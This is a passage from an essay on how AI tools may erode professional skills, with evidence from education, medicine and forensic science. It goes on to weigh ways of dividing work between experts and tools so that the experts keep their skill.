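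The best evidence comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes. They randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to give hints instead of solutions, or without AI. Compared with students who practised without AI, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Those given hints did 127% better during practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, though the trial can't exclude a small loss. But despite their higher practice scores, the students given hints apparently learned no more than those who had no AI.

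A hint leaves the student to produce the answer, and the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this matters. In the fraction experiments, everyone who gave a wrong answer then saw the correct solution, with or without AI, but only those with AI could get a solution before trying the problem. Some of them did, which may explain why the AI group later did worse. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, also described by Fan, people practised writing empathetic responses, then received an assessment and guidance from the AI. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

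Trainees also need to find out when they are wrong. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study found out when their code failed to run. Trainees who misread a hard drive or X-ray need a teacher, a known answer or a tool to discover the mistake, and software could be especially useful for this. In a small trial described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, residents who learned to read ultrasound images with software scored 52 after training, compared with 54 for those taught in person by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. These scores would be evidence of learning only if the residents took the final test without the software. Even then, the result would be fragile because the trial had only 12 residents in three groups.

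Asking trainees to reflect may not be enough. Fan cites a trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which students who received specific feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those only prompted to reflect on it. The trial measured revision rather than learning, but beginners who don't know what is wrong may have little to reflect on. The feedback also has to be correct. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students diagnosed less accurately with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. A student could learn an error that an experienced doctor might have noticed.

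Not every result supports having trainees answer first. Fan reports that when Contractor and Reyes gave people an assistant without requiring them to try alone, participants' scores on a later unaided test rose by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among those who had asked for explanations, which suggests that a good explanation can also teach. Those who had used the assistant to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

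The case for having trainees answer first is plausible but incomplete, because none of these studies randomly assigned trainee analysts to see a tool's answer before or after giving their own and then tested them without the tool. The Italian radiology residents said they would prefer to see the AI's score after forming their own, which suggests that trainees would accept answering first.

### From one hour to several years

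Shen and Tamkin note that skills ideally form over months to years, but they tested people at the end of a session lasting about an hour. A trainee who lets a tool do most of the work hour after hour, for years, will probably learn less. But the losses don't necessarily add up. A developer who learned little about Trio on Monday could learn it on Thursday when a program fails, and someone who needs Trio for a job has more reason to learn it than a participant who will never use it again.

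The gap could also grow, because a trainee who never learns from easy cases may not be ready to learn from hard ones. Newer tools could make this worse. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which do more of the work unprompted, to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they studied did.

Some studies cover longer periods. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot and took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower. Fan also cites records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could answer, and their scores fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Students may have been learning less and using AI to hide it, although other things may also have changed over the same period. *When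 the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) likewise finds signs of AI-assisted practice among newer cohorts of learners, but its field data can't establish that AI caused the change.

The longest follow-up of professional training is the Polish one, which suggests the opposite but included only six doctors. A randomised trial lasting a year or more would give better evidence. With about 30 trainees in each group, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. To have the same chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, it would need about 400 in each group, more than most hospitals or forensic laboratories could supply.

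Professional trainees also have supervisors, who may notice a problem that an online experiment would leave uncorrected, depending on what they check. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. A supervisor who only read the note would have had no reason to worry. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) propose that hospitals schedule practice sessions without digital aids. This is their opinion, and they acknowledge that systematic evidence is limited, but such sessions would at least let supervisors see what residents can do alone while there is still time to teach them.

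## Whether the lost skill still matters

A hospital that holds practice sessions without AI takes doctors away from patients, and a laboratory whose examiners work some cases by hand completes fewer overall. This practice is worthwhile only if someone will need the skill. Often nobody will, and some people regard the loss of such skills as a normal part of progress.

### The case for letting skills go

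In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes that most deskilling is benign "if you take the long view". Sailors stopped reading the stars in detail when they got sextants, and stopped using sextants when they got satellite navigation. Engineers swapped slide rules for calculators. Each time, people could do less on their own but got better results. An engineer could stay quick with a slide rule only by taking hours away from something more useful.

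Appiah also argues that we should compare people who use a tool with people who don't. He sets the six-point fall in the Polish colonoscopy study against pooled data from 24,000 patients, in which AI raised detection by roughly 20%. He reasons that patients benefit if the software is nearly always on, even if their doctors have become slightly worse without it.

The comparison is the right one, but these figures are inconclusive. Raising the Polish doctors' later unaided rate of 22.4% by a fifth gives about 27%, which is still below the 28.4% they achieved before they had AI. It is doubtful that AI caused the fall, but if it did, its help might not have made up for the lost skill. Aided performance depends partly on what the expert contributes. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) similarly argues that tools designed to work with a person, such as a stethoscope, help only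 if the user has the relevant expertise.

Surgery offers a more recent example of a skill that became less necessary. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a talk by Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. Chehade once worried that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because they can deal with many of those complications without doing so.

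Evidence from gallbladder removal suggests he is mostly right. *Chronic Cholecystitis* cites a study of 4,013 planned keyhole operations in which surgeons switched to open surgery in 67, or 1.7%. At that rate, a surgeon who removes 100 gallbladders a year would switch about twice, and those two patients still need someone who can do open surgery. According to *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, young surgeons can no longer learn this skill in training, and one who has to switch should ask a more experienced colleague for help. That advice will get harder to follow as the surgeons who trained before keyhole surgery retire. The remaining open operations also tend to be difficult, with severe inflammation or uncontrolled bleeding, so a trainee can't begin on easy cases. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms.

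Keyhole surgery also differs from AI in that the surgeon keeps practising. She has exchanged one skill for another, but she still operates every week and uses her knowledge of anatomy. An analyst who approves finished interpretations may not be practising much at all.

### What earlier tools did to people's skills

Research on pocket calculators gives some support to the optimists. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled 53 studies of schoolchildren. On tests without calculators, children who had used them in lessons calculated at least as well as children who hadn't, and were better at solving problems. But these children were still being taught mathematics, so the result is mainly evidence against never-skilling. Ellington had too little data to tell whether calculators affected skill retention, which matters more for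 deskilling.

Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, which linked the use of digital technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. It covered 57 studies and 411,430 adults over 50, according to *Pandora's box*, and the link remained after adjustment for health, wealth and other differences. But people whose minds are already declining may give up on new devices, which would make technology look protective. People can also lose a professional skill without any general cognitive decline, as the Finnish accountants did when they forgot how to track depreciation differences.

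Evidence about a specific skill is less comforting. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which also declined faster over three years. The study can't rule out other causes, but it is more directly relevant to the deskilling claim because it examined the ability that the tool replaces.

The history of earlier technologies gives little reason to fear that AI will make people generally less intelligent, but it doesn't rule out the loss of particular skills. Margondai and colleagues add that AI might differ from earlier tools because generative AI can take over reasoning itself, while calculators and notebooks took over arithmetic and storage. They don't present this as an established finding.

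### What an accountable expert still has to do

At the same event as Chehade, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) answers that people should keep fundamental skills. It accepts the use of a pocket calculator but objects to having a language model write one's first academic essay. A professional may find it easier to start from what she remains responsible for. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, point out that a surgeon who follows AI's advice to perform the wrong operation is still responsible for it. They conclude that surgeons must be able to work safely when AI is wrong or unavailable, which they consider more important than using it fluently.

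An analyst can sometimes notice a wrong output just by knowing the tool. An examiner who knows that her program reports times in UTC can correct for Berlin time without knowing how to decode a Registry entry. But knowing the tool helps only with faults that someone has already discovered. Osborne's fear that AI will erode reviewers' ability to challenge it applies to undiscovered faults. To catch those, an analyst needs her own idea of the answer, though a rough one may be enough. The DNA analyst who recognised at a glance that a mixture came mostly from one person couldn't have calculated the likelihood ratio by hand in any reasonable time.

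People who lose the tool need the old skill in full only if the work can't wait. A pilot still has to land the aircraft when the automation fails, but a fingerprint examiner whose database is down for a day can usually search it the next day. If managers withdraw the tool for good, as they did at the accounting firm, people may have time to relearn the work, but clients will suffer in the meantime.

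Appiah proposes that organisations keep such "reserve skills" in a few people. His example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back celestial navigation in case an enemy jams GPS. The US Navy confirms that the Academy dropped the subject in 2006 and that the Navy later reinstated it. But according to the magazine Ocean Navigator, the teaching that resumed in 2015 took up three hours of a broader course and left out the core of a celestial navigator's work. Three hours might introduce officers to the subject, but the Navy would need more thoroughly trained people to navigate by the stars.

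A few specialists can also protect everyone from a fault that affects many cases, because they need to find it only once. They help much less with an isolated error, such as one misread message, unless someone sends them that case.

Analysts need the most skill for cases unlike those the tool was built for. When software can't extract the messages from a new phone, knowing why it failed isn't enough to recover them. Even the old skill may not be enough. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that doctors can keep every diagnostic skill they learned and still fall short, because medicine now regroups patients by molecular features and predicted risk. If he is right, practising on old cases won't fully prepare anyone for new ones.

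In court, an expert must explain what the tool did, what assumptions it used and how often it has been wrong in tests. A DNA analyst can do this without being able to repeat the calculation. But to defend her conclusion, she needs to know more than how the software works. If the other side's expert says that four people contributed to the mixture instead of three, she has to explain from the chart why she chose three.

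### What practice is worth

Suppose a laboratory handles 10,000 cases a year with a tool that is wrong in 0.5% of them. Analysts catch 60% of the tool's errors if they regularly practise without it, and 20% if they don't. These figures are all invented.

errors prevented by practice = cases × tool's error rate × difference in catch rates

= 10,000 × 0.005 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 20 a year

Suppose also that the laboratory has 20 analysts who each practise for 12 days a year, at a cost of €400 a day. Practice then costs €96,000 a year, or €4,800 for each error it prevents. That is cheap if the error could send an innocent person to prison, but perhaps not if it is a small mistake in a depreciation schedule that someone can correct later.

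The table shows what happens as the tool improves, if the catch rates and the cost of practice stay the same.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong outputs a year | Missed with practice | Missed without practice | Prevented by practice | Cost per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 | €4,800 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | €24,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | €240,000 |

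Unpractised analysts using the tool with a 0.1% error rate miss eight errors a year, compared with 20 for practised analysts using the tool with a 0.5% error rate. This favours letting the skill lapse, and a laboratory that could afford only one improvement should buy the better tool.

But the catch rates will probably fall, because rarer errors are harder to catch. People pay less attention when little goes wrong, and they may also check a better tool less carefully. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Developers also tend to fix the obvious errors first, and the rest may look much like correct answers.

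This could make practice worth less or more. If the catch rates for the 0.1% tool fell to 30% with practice and 10% without, practice would prevent two errors a year, at €48,000 each. If they fell to 50% with practice and zero without, because only practised analysts could see the remaining errors, it would prevent five, at €19,200 each. The value of practice depends on the difference between the two rates, but nobody seems to have measured how that difference changes as a tool improves.

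Analysts can also overrule the tool when it is right. The 0.5% tool gives 9,950 correct answers a year. If practice made analysts more confident and they wrongly overruled an additional 0.2% of these, they would add about 20 errors and cancel the benefit. With the 0.1% tool, an additional 0.04% would be enough to cancel it. To reduce errors overall, practice has to make analysts better at telling the tool's right answers from its wrong ones.

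The calculation leaves out the times when the tool isn't available. The laboratory handles about 200 cases a week. If those cases couldn't wait, and practised analysts got 80% right by hand while unpractised ones got 74%, the unpractised analysts would make 12 more errors in a week without the tool. Improving the tool's accuracy wouldn't reduce that number. A laboratory with a nearly perfect tool might therefore maintain the skill mainly for outages, and how much skill it needs to maintain depends on how likely a long outage is and whether the work can wait.

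### Which part of the job disappears

A tool can also change who does the job. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends on which tasks the tool removes. Most occupations combine tasks that need a lot of training with others that need little. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people are qualified to do it, so pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the harder tasks, less-trained people can enter the occupation, so pay falls and employment rises.

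They illustrate this with two kinds of American clerk who lost their routine work to computers. Accounting clerks were left with more problem-solving, and inventory clerks with more counting and stocking. The table gives employment and typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
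| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Thompson gave MIT Sloan a simpler example. Taxi drivers once needed to know a city's streets. After GPS replaced that knowledge, there were many more drivers, and they earned less.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea by comparing official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018. They treated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay rose by about 1.8% and its employment fell by about 5%, compared with similar occupations whose number of tasks had changed by the same amount.

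These are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also calculated how each job's expertise would have changed if all its routine tasks from 1977 had disappeared. Pay fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it, which is better evidence that automation played a part. The corresponding result for employment was clear only after they left out four occupations, including telephone operators, whose numbers had collapsed. Their measure of expertise is also crude. It underrates executives, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "improve efficiency".

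By this argument, tools may affect fingerprint examiners and digital examiners differently. An AFIS took over searching through fingerprint files and left examiners the difficult comparisons. Software that decides what a suspect's messages mean would take over the most expert part of a digital examiner's job. A laboratory could then hire people at lower pay to run it, which is deskilling in Braverman's sense. Its existing examiners would also stop practising their hardest task, and that is the skill they would be most likely to lose, although Autor and Thompson measured only what jobs require, not individual workers' abilities.

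Their model also assumes that once a machine can do a task, nobody needs the expertise for it any more. That is reasonable for taxi drivers, because a passenger soon notices if the car is going the wrong way, but it is in dispute for analysts. If a person still has to check the software's reading of the messages, the job needs the old expertise even though nobody uses it day to day. An employer who hires people without it will save on wages immediately but may not find out for years how much the checks mattered.

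### When the tool is better than the expert

AI's recent progress strengthens the case for letting skills lapse, because better tools leave fewer errors for a practised expert to catch. Tanner describes a Harvard-led study in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or surpassed trained doctors at emergency triage, choosing tests, and managing cases. That model dates from 2024, and much stronger ones were available by late 2026.

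Adding an expert to an AI can make the results worse. In an experiment that Appiah describes, people were better than an AI at telling similar birds apart, and the two together did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake hotel reviews, but people second-guessed it too often and made the results worse. Margondai and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, found the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's models, but a study by Goh and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4. Doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

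The need to handle unfamiliar cases is a weaker argument for keeping human skill than it used to be. In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still listed solving new kinds of problems among people's lasting advantages, citing ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles on which leading AI systems scored under 5% in 2025. But they added that several advantages people had in 2023 and 2024 shrank or disappeared while they were writing. Strange cases, such as a damaged phone with half its messages missing, may therefore not always need a person.

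Progress in automation also makes the lost skill matter more in one respect, because a tool that interprets the evidence takes over the skill an expert would need to check it. An expert who can neither outperform the tool nor recognise its mistakes may still have to sign the report. Margondai and colleagues cite Green's survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

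A laboratory in this position might do better to tell the court how often the tool is wrong on cases with known answers. Making such cases, by mixing DNA from known people or sending messages from a test phone, takes little skill in interpretation. But real cases contain things nobody thought to include in a test. The laboratory can find out how often the tool gets those wrong only if it has independent evidence of what happened, or someone who can still work it out without the tool.

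## Ways of dividing the work that may preserve skill

Analysts will stay able to work without a tool only if they regularly work without one. James and Gladyshev wanted to divide the work by phase, with software doing the preliminary examination of a seized computer and experts doing the thorough one. The expert and the tool can also interpret the same evidence, in which case it matters which goes first. Researchers have mostly tested whether people make better decisions while using the tool, and seldom whether they can still do the work alone months later.

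### From no algorithm to algorithm alone

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, describe six levels at which a forensic laboratory can use an algorithm, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their main example is fingerprint comparison. They mean algorithms that assess how strong the evidence is, and they count AFIS searches as compatible with Level 0.

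| Level | What the algorithm does | Judgement the examiner still practises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The whole comparison and the conclusion |
| 1 | Offers an optional check after she has formed an opinion | The same, and whether to consult the algorithm and heed it |
| 2 | Provides a compulsory check after she has formed an opinion | The whole comparison and the conclusion, though written rules settle any conflict |
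| 3 | Gives its result before she forms an opinion | Weighing the result against what she sees |
| 4 | Reaches the conclusion | Whether the algorithm suits this print and has run correctly |
| 5 | Works with no human involvement | None |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is the important one for preserving skill. Up to Level 2, the examiner has to compare the prints and decide before she sees the algorithm's result. At Level 3, she sees the result first and may look mainly for features that fit it, as the FBI's examiners did with Mayfield's print.

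Swofford and Champod recommend Level 2 or Level 3 for fingerprints, because examiners would still give their own opinion and courts would probably accept the evidence. They wanted to make conclusions more consistent and base them on data, not to prevent deskilling. They cite a review of 136 studies in which statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate, on average, than clinicians'. They would start each laboratory with a short pilot at Level 1 and expect laboratories to move up as the technology improves. An examiner whose laboratory followed this path would eventually stop making her own comparisons.

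The lower levels aren't available for every kind of evidence. With a complicated DNA mixture, an analyst can form her own opinion first on only some parts of the problem, such as the number of contributors.

Research on automation in general also suggests that its effects depend on which part of the work people hand over. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher if the system takes over a later stage of the work or does more within a stage. As the degree rose, people performed better in routine operation but worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when a system went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. For a fingerprint examiner, this is roughly the difference between software that marks ridge endings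 and software that proposes an identification.

However, people can do badly after automation fails because they had lost track of what was happening, even if they have lost no skill. Experiments like these can't show what years of automation do to an expert. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to a critic of their research, also doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. The meta-analysis is therefore a reason to be careful about tools that propose conclusions, but it doesn't establish that keeping to Level 2 preserves skill.

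### Judging first

In a judge-first design, the analyst records her conclusion before she sees the tool's output. The software can enforce this by hiding its result until she submits her conclusion and reasons. She then compares her conclusion with the tool's. If they differ, she looks at the evidence again and notes why she did or didn't change her mind.

After the Mayfield error, the FBI laboratory adopted part of this design by requiring examiners to record a print's features first. Some doctors now recommend the full version. "Do the work first, consult AI second," the psychiatrist Arthur Lazarus advises in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* similarly accepts using AI to polish a report's language after the expert has formed an opinion, but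 finds it much harder to justify using AI to propose what caused a person's condition or whether the person is faking it.

Judging first changes people's decisions, though not always for the better. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists use an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seemed attached to their first answers, which protects people from a tool's mistakes but also makes them ignore good advice. Ignoring it will do more harm as tools become more accurate than experts.

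The experiment didn't test whether judging first preserves skill. It might do so because the analyst does the whole interpretation every time. But she may start submitting hasty first answers because she knows the tool's answer will follow. A laboratory could discourage this by scoring first answers as well as final ones.

The radiologists in Fogliato's study took no longer when they judged cases before seeing the AI's output. But an analyst whose tool normally saves her hours of interpretation would lose most of that saving if she judged first, so a busy laboratory might have analysts do this only for a sample of cases.

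*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed radiation specialists at a North American hospital system for a year after they began planning cancer treatments with AI. One physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted the AI's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. He said it kept their brains sharp. The bet takes little time, but it rewards anticipating what the AI will do, including its mistakes, which isn't quite the same skill as planning a good treatment.

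### The tool as a second reader

When software acts as a second reader, the analyst finishes her interpretation and then the tool checks it. This is Level 2 in Swofford and Champod's scheme. It differs from judging first because the analyst doesn't use the tool's result to revise her opinion.

Suppose a laboratory reports an identification only if the algorithm gives the pair of prints a score of at least 60. An examiner identifies a thumbprint as the suspect's, but the algorithm gives the pair 45. At Level 1 she could overrule the algorithm on her own, but here she must follow the laboratory's written procedure. Under that procedure, the prints might go to another examiner who knows neither her conclusion nor the score. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* calls this blind verification, and explains that it keeps one examiner's conclusion from influencing another's.

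The examiner practises everything she did before the laboratory bought the algorithm. She also finds out when its result differs from hers, which most examiners rarely learn from casework. This feedback is useful only if someone then works out which result is right, because the algorithm's may be wrong.

For years, American breast radiologists used software roughly as a second reader. They were supposed to read a mammogram themselves, then turn on the software's marks for suspicious areas. In 2015, Constance Lehman and colleagues compared large numbers of mammograms read with and without the software and found that it hadn't made radiologists more accurate. Radiologists who worked both ways detected a smaller share of cancers when they had the software. They may have searched less carefully because they expected the marks to show anything they missed, or some may have looked at the marks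 too early. That software was much weaker than current AI, so a modern second reader could well do better. But requiring radiologists to read the mammogram first doesn't guarantee that they will read it carefully.

This evidence also concerns decisions people make with the tool, so it can't show whether a second reader preserves unaided skill. Still, there is little reason to expect the skill to fade under this design if analysts keep working as carefully as before.

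The main drawback is that the laboratory saves no time on the original interpretation. Swofford and Champod add that the examiner can't use the algorithm's result when she weighs the evidence, even if it would have helped. The design also works better for evidence that can easily be re-examined, such as a fingerprint. A doctor who wanted software to check a finished colonoscopy might have to reinsert the instrument.

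### Taking turns with the tool

Another approach is to switch the tool off for some days or cases, so that the expert sometimes does all the work herself.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the best-known experiment on handing work back to people, which concerned attention. Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while monitoring an automated system that looked after the engines. In one group, everyone had to take over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring the system poorly had to. Both arrangements improved participants' monitoring of the automation.

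Ten minutes of manual work can therefore make people more attentive for a while. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites this experiment, among several, as evidence for a list of benefits that includes maintaining skills. But the participants spent only an hour and a half in the simulator, and the researchers measured how well participants monitored the system. The result is evidence that handing work back to people reduces complacency, but it can't establish that this prevents deskilling.

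The Polish colonoscopy study comes closest to testing alternation with experts, because its doctors had AI on some days and not on others. If the AI caused the fall in their unaided detection, alternating days was not enough to protect their skill. But a change in the patients may have caused the fall instead, and the Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI, showed no decline. So alternation may help, but a hospital shouldn't assume that it will preserve its doctors' skill.

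Alternating between days with and without AI might not preserve skill, because doctors have no particular reason to search harder on the days without it and don't find out what they missed. Volz's experiment is slightly more encouraging, since the students who alternated did almost as well at the end as those who always worked by hand.

Alternation can also harm the people the experts serve. In the pooled colonoscopy trials, software raised detection by eight percentage points. If it helped a hospital's doctors equally, switching it off for 100 patients would leave about eight of them with undetected adenomas, to preserve a skill that mostly benefits others. A forensic laboratory can avoid this by running the tool on every case after the analyst has finished, but that is one of the previous two designs, not alternation.

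### Practice sessions and known cases

Experts can also practise on cases where a mistake does no harm. A laboratory might set aside a day each month for analysts to solve old cases without the tool, and formally test the analysts once or twice a year. It can also mix cases with known answers into the ordinary workload. Airport security software similarly adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

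Practising on cases with known answers has two advantages over switching the tool off. The cases can include rare problems that an analyst might not see for years, and she can find out whether she was right. Volz's manual group practised every two weeks without feedback and still got worse, so practice without feedback may preserve a skill poorly, at least in beginners.

Ehsan and colleagues describe why some experts felt they needed practice. They held 24 interviews and five workshops and watched staff at work in 52 sessions. The AI made radiation planning 15% faster, but by the ninth month at least three dosimetrists, the specialists who design the plans, said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI during a workshop, they could, but it took longer than it used to. One participant felt they had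 "unlearned some optimizations". The exercise was informal and the researchers had no earlier scores for comparison, so the result is closer to the Finnish accountants' testimony than to a measurement.

A few of the staff had already started practising without the AI. One made at least one plan a week this way, and another outlined tumours by hand once a week, officially as "quality assurance for AI validation". Later participants proposed monthly drills with the AI off. The reports show what busy experts will do voluntarily, but nobody tested whether those who practised kept more skill than those who didn't.

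Pilots have the most experience with compulsory tests. Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in AAMCNews that medicine could learn from their simulator checks, and that AI tools could periodically test or coach their users. But the pilots in Casner's study had passed such checks for years and still struggled to diagnose faulty instruments. A test preserves the skill it covers, and people who know what it will include may practice only that. Surprise cases would be better, and laboratories would have to vary them.

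Swofford and Champod want laboratories to test examiners' competence before letting them use an algorithm, and to monitor them afterwards with proficiency tests and audits. These tests mainly cover whether examiners can apply the algorithm correctly, so an examiner at Level 4 could pass every year without being able to compare two prints herself. A laboratory that wants to preserve that skill needs to test it separately, with the algorithm off.

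Manual practice takes time that managers may want for something else. When a physicist in the radiation study called for manual practice time, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." Other participants argued that staff should spend the time AI saved on practice and on reviewing one another's work. A hospital would then give up some of the productivity it had bought the AI for. This is easier to justify if experts feel they need the practice. At the meeting Tanner reports on, Eric Poon of Duke Health said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

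### Making the user reason

Some designs still provide the tool's answer but make it harder to accept without thinking. The interface might wait half a minute before showing the answer, show it only on request, or require the user to type a reason for agreeing. It could also display the tool's uncertainty, or prompt users to recheck their work when they approve several answers within seconds.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs of this kind in 2021. They asked 199 people recruited online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it. People who faced these obstacles were less likely to accept wrong suggestions than people who got only explanations, but they still accepted some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the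 designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than others, who may need the help more.

This is decent evidence that friction can improve decisions in the short term. But choosing ingredients requires little expertise, and the experiment didn't test whether people could do the task better alone afterwards. Deciding first probably exercises the whole skill, while typing a reason for agreeing exercises the ability to check an answer. That ability is useful but may not be enough when there is no answer to check.

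The accountants at AccComp rarely looked at the explanations available for every figure, so optional prompts may have little effect. Compulsory prompts can fail too, because people learn to type "looks fine". Participants in the radiation study preferred to act on signs of carelessness. One said that approving three plans in a row without real thought was the cue to review a case with the AI off. A group that later tried the researchers' proposals suggested using a red dot to mark plans approved with a single click, then having a colleague review them without the AI.

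That group worked through an imagined case at a workshop, so its members could judge whether the idea seemed practical but not whether it worked. A quick approval could mean that the user has stopped thinking or that an expert has recognised an easy case. One of the dosimetrists used to make three or four candidate plans by hand, but often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. The finished plans stayed within acceptable limits, so measuring only their quality would not have revealed the change.

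### Showing colleagues' reasons

Analysts can also learn from how colleagues use the tool. After staff in the radiation study complained that they were accepting plans they didn't understand, the researchers added a log to the software. The log appeared beside each AI plan and showed what colleagues had done in similar cases, when, and why.

The log could include things the AI had no data on. For example, a doctor could record having changed a plan because a foreign patient's visa limited how long treatment could last. Someone with a similar patient would then know why the AI's plan might be unsuitable. Participants said the log helped them decide when to trust the AI, and that seeing colleagues overrule it reminded them to check its plans themselves.

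Some also said the log "sharpened [their] manual skills", but the study offers little support for that. It had no comparison group without the log, and nobody tested participants' manual planning before and after they got it. Staff were already reviewing log entries at a workshop in the sixth month, and three months later dosimetrists still reported that their manual skills had declined. Perhaps those skills would have declined further without the log, but reading why a colleague rejected a plan is quite different from making one.

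Employers can also use a log like this against the people who write in it, and later writers may follow whoever wrote first. Ehsan and colleagues let only clinicians see the entries, gave them the option of hiding their names and kept the data out of performance reviews. The clinicians thought their habit of challenging one another would prevent groupthink. A forensic laboratory would have to be more careful, because a colleague's earlier conclusion about the same evidence could bias an examiner. The laboratory could let her see the log only after she had recorded her own conclusion.

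### What institutions have adopted

Most institutional safeguards so far concern whether the tool is good enough. In *A Responsible Artificial Intelligence Framework for Forensic Science* (Stacey, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), researchers in New Zealand set out a questionnaire, guidelines and a register of projects for forensic organisations that develop or adopt AI. They demonstrate the framework on Lumi Drug Scan, an AI system that detects illegal drugs in real time. Osborne, who works at the same institute as the researchers, recommends the framework as a way to put good intentions into practice. She also argues that people who review a tool's output need the ability, authority and time to challenge it, and that before buying a tool, laboratories should ask what will happen when a person disagrees with it.

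These precautions are sensible, and an organisation that has to list a project's risks may well think of deskilling. But a laboratory could document its tool thoroughly and still have examiners who never work without it. General standards are less developed. The international standards organisation ASTM began drafting a standard for AI in forensic laboratories in August 2025, noting that no minimum requirements existed for laboratories setting up such systems (ASTM, 2025).

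In October 2026, *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reported that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital system, examines every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Its president of academic delivery warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Examining tools in advance can keep bad ones away from trainees, but a tool that is nearly always right can also stop them from learning, so hospitals must also control when trainees use it.

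Medical schools are trying ways to divide work between students and AI on a small scale. AAMCNews describes a professor at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, and one at the University of Georgia who advises students to use their brains first and check AI second. The University of Missouri has students look for errors in AI output, which gives them more practice at checking answers than at producing them.

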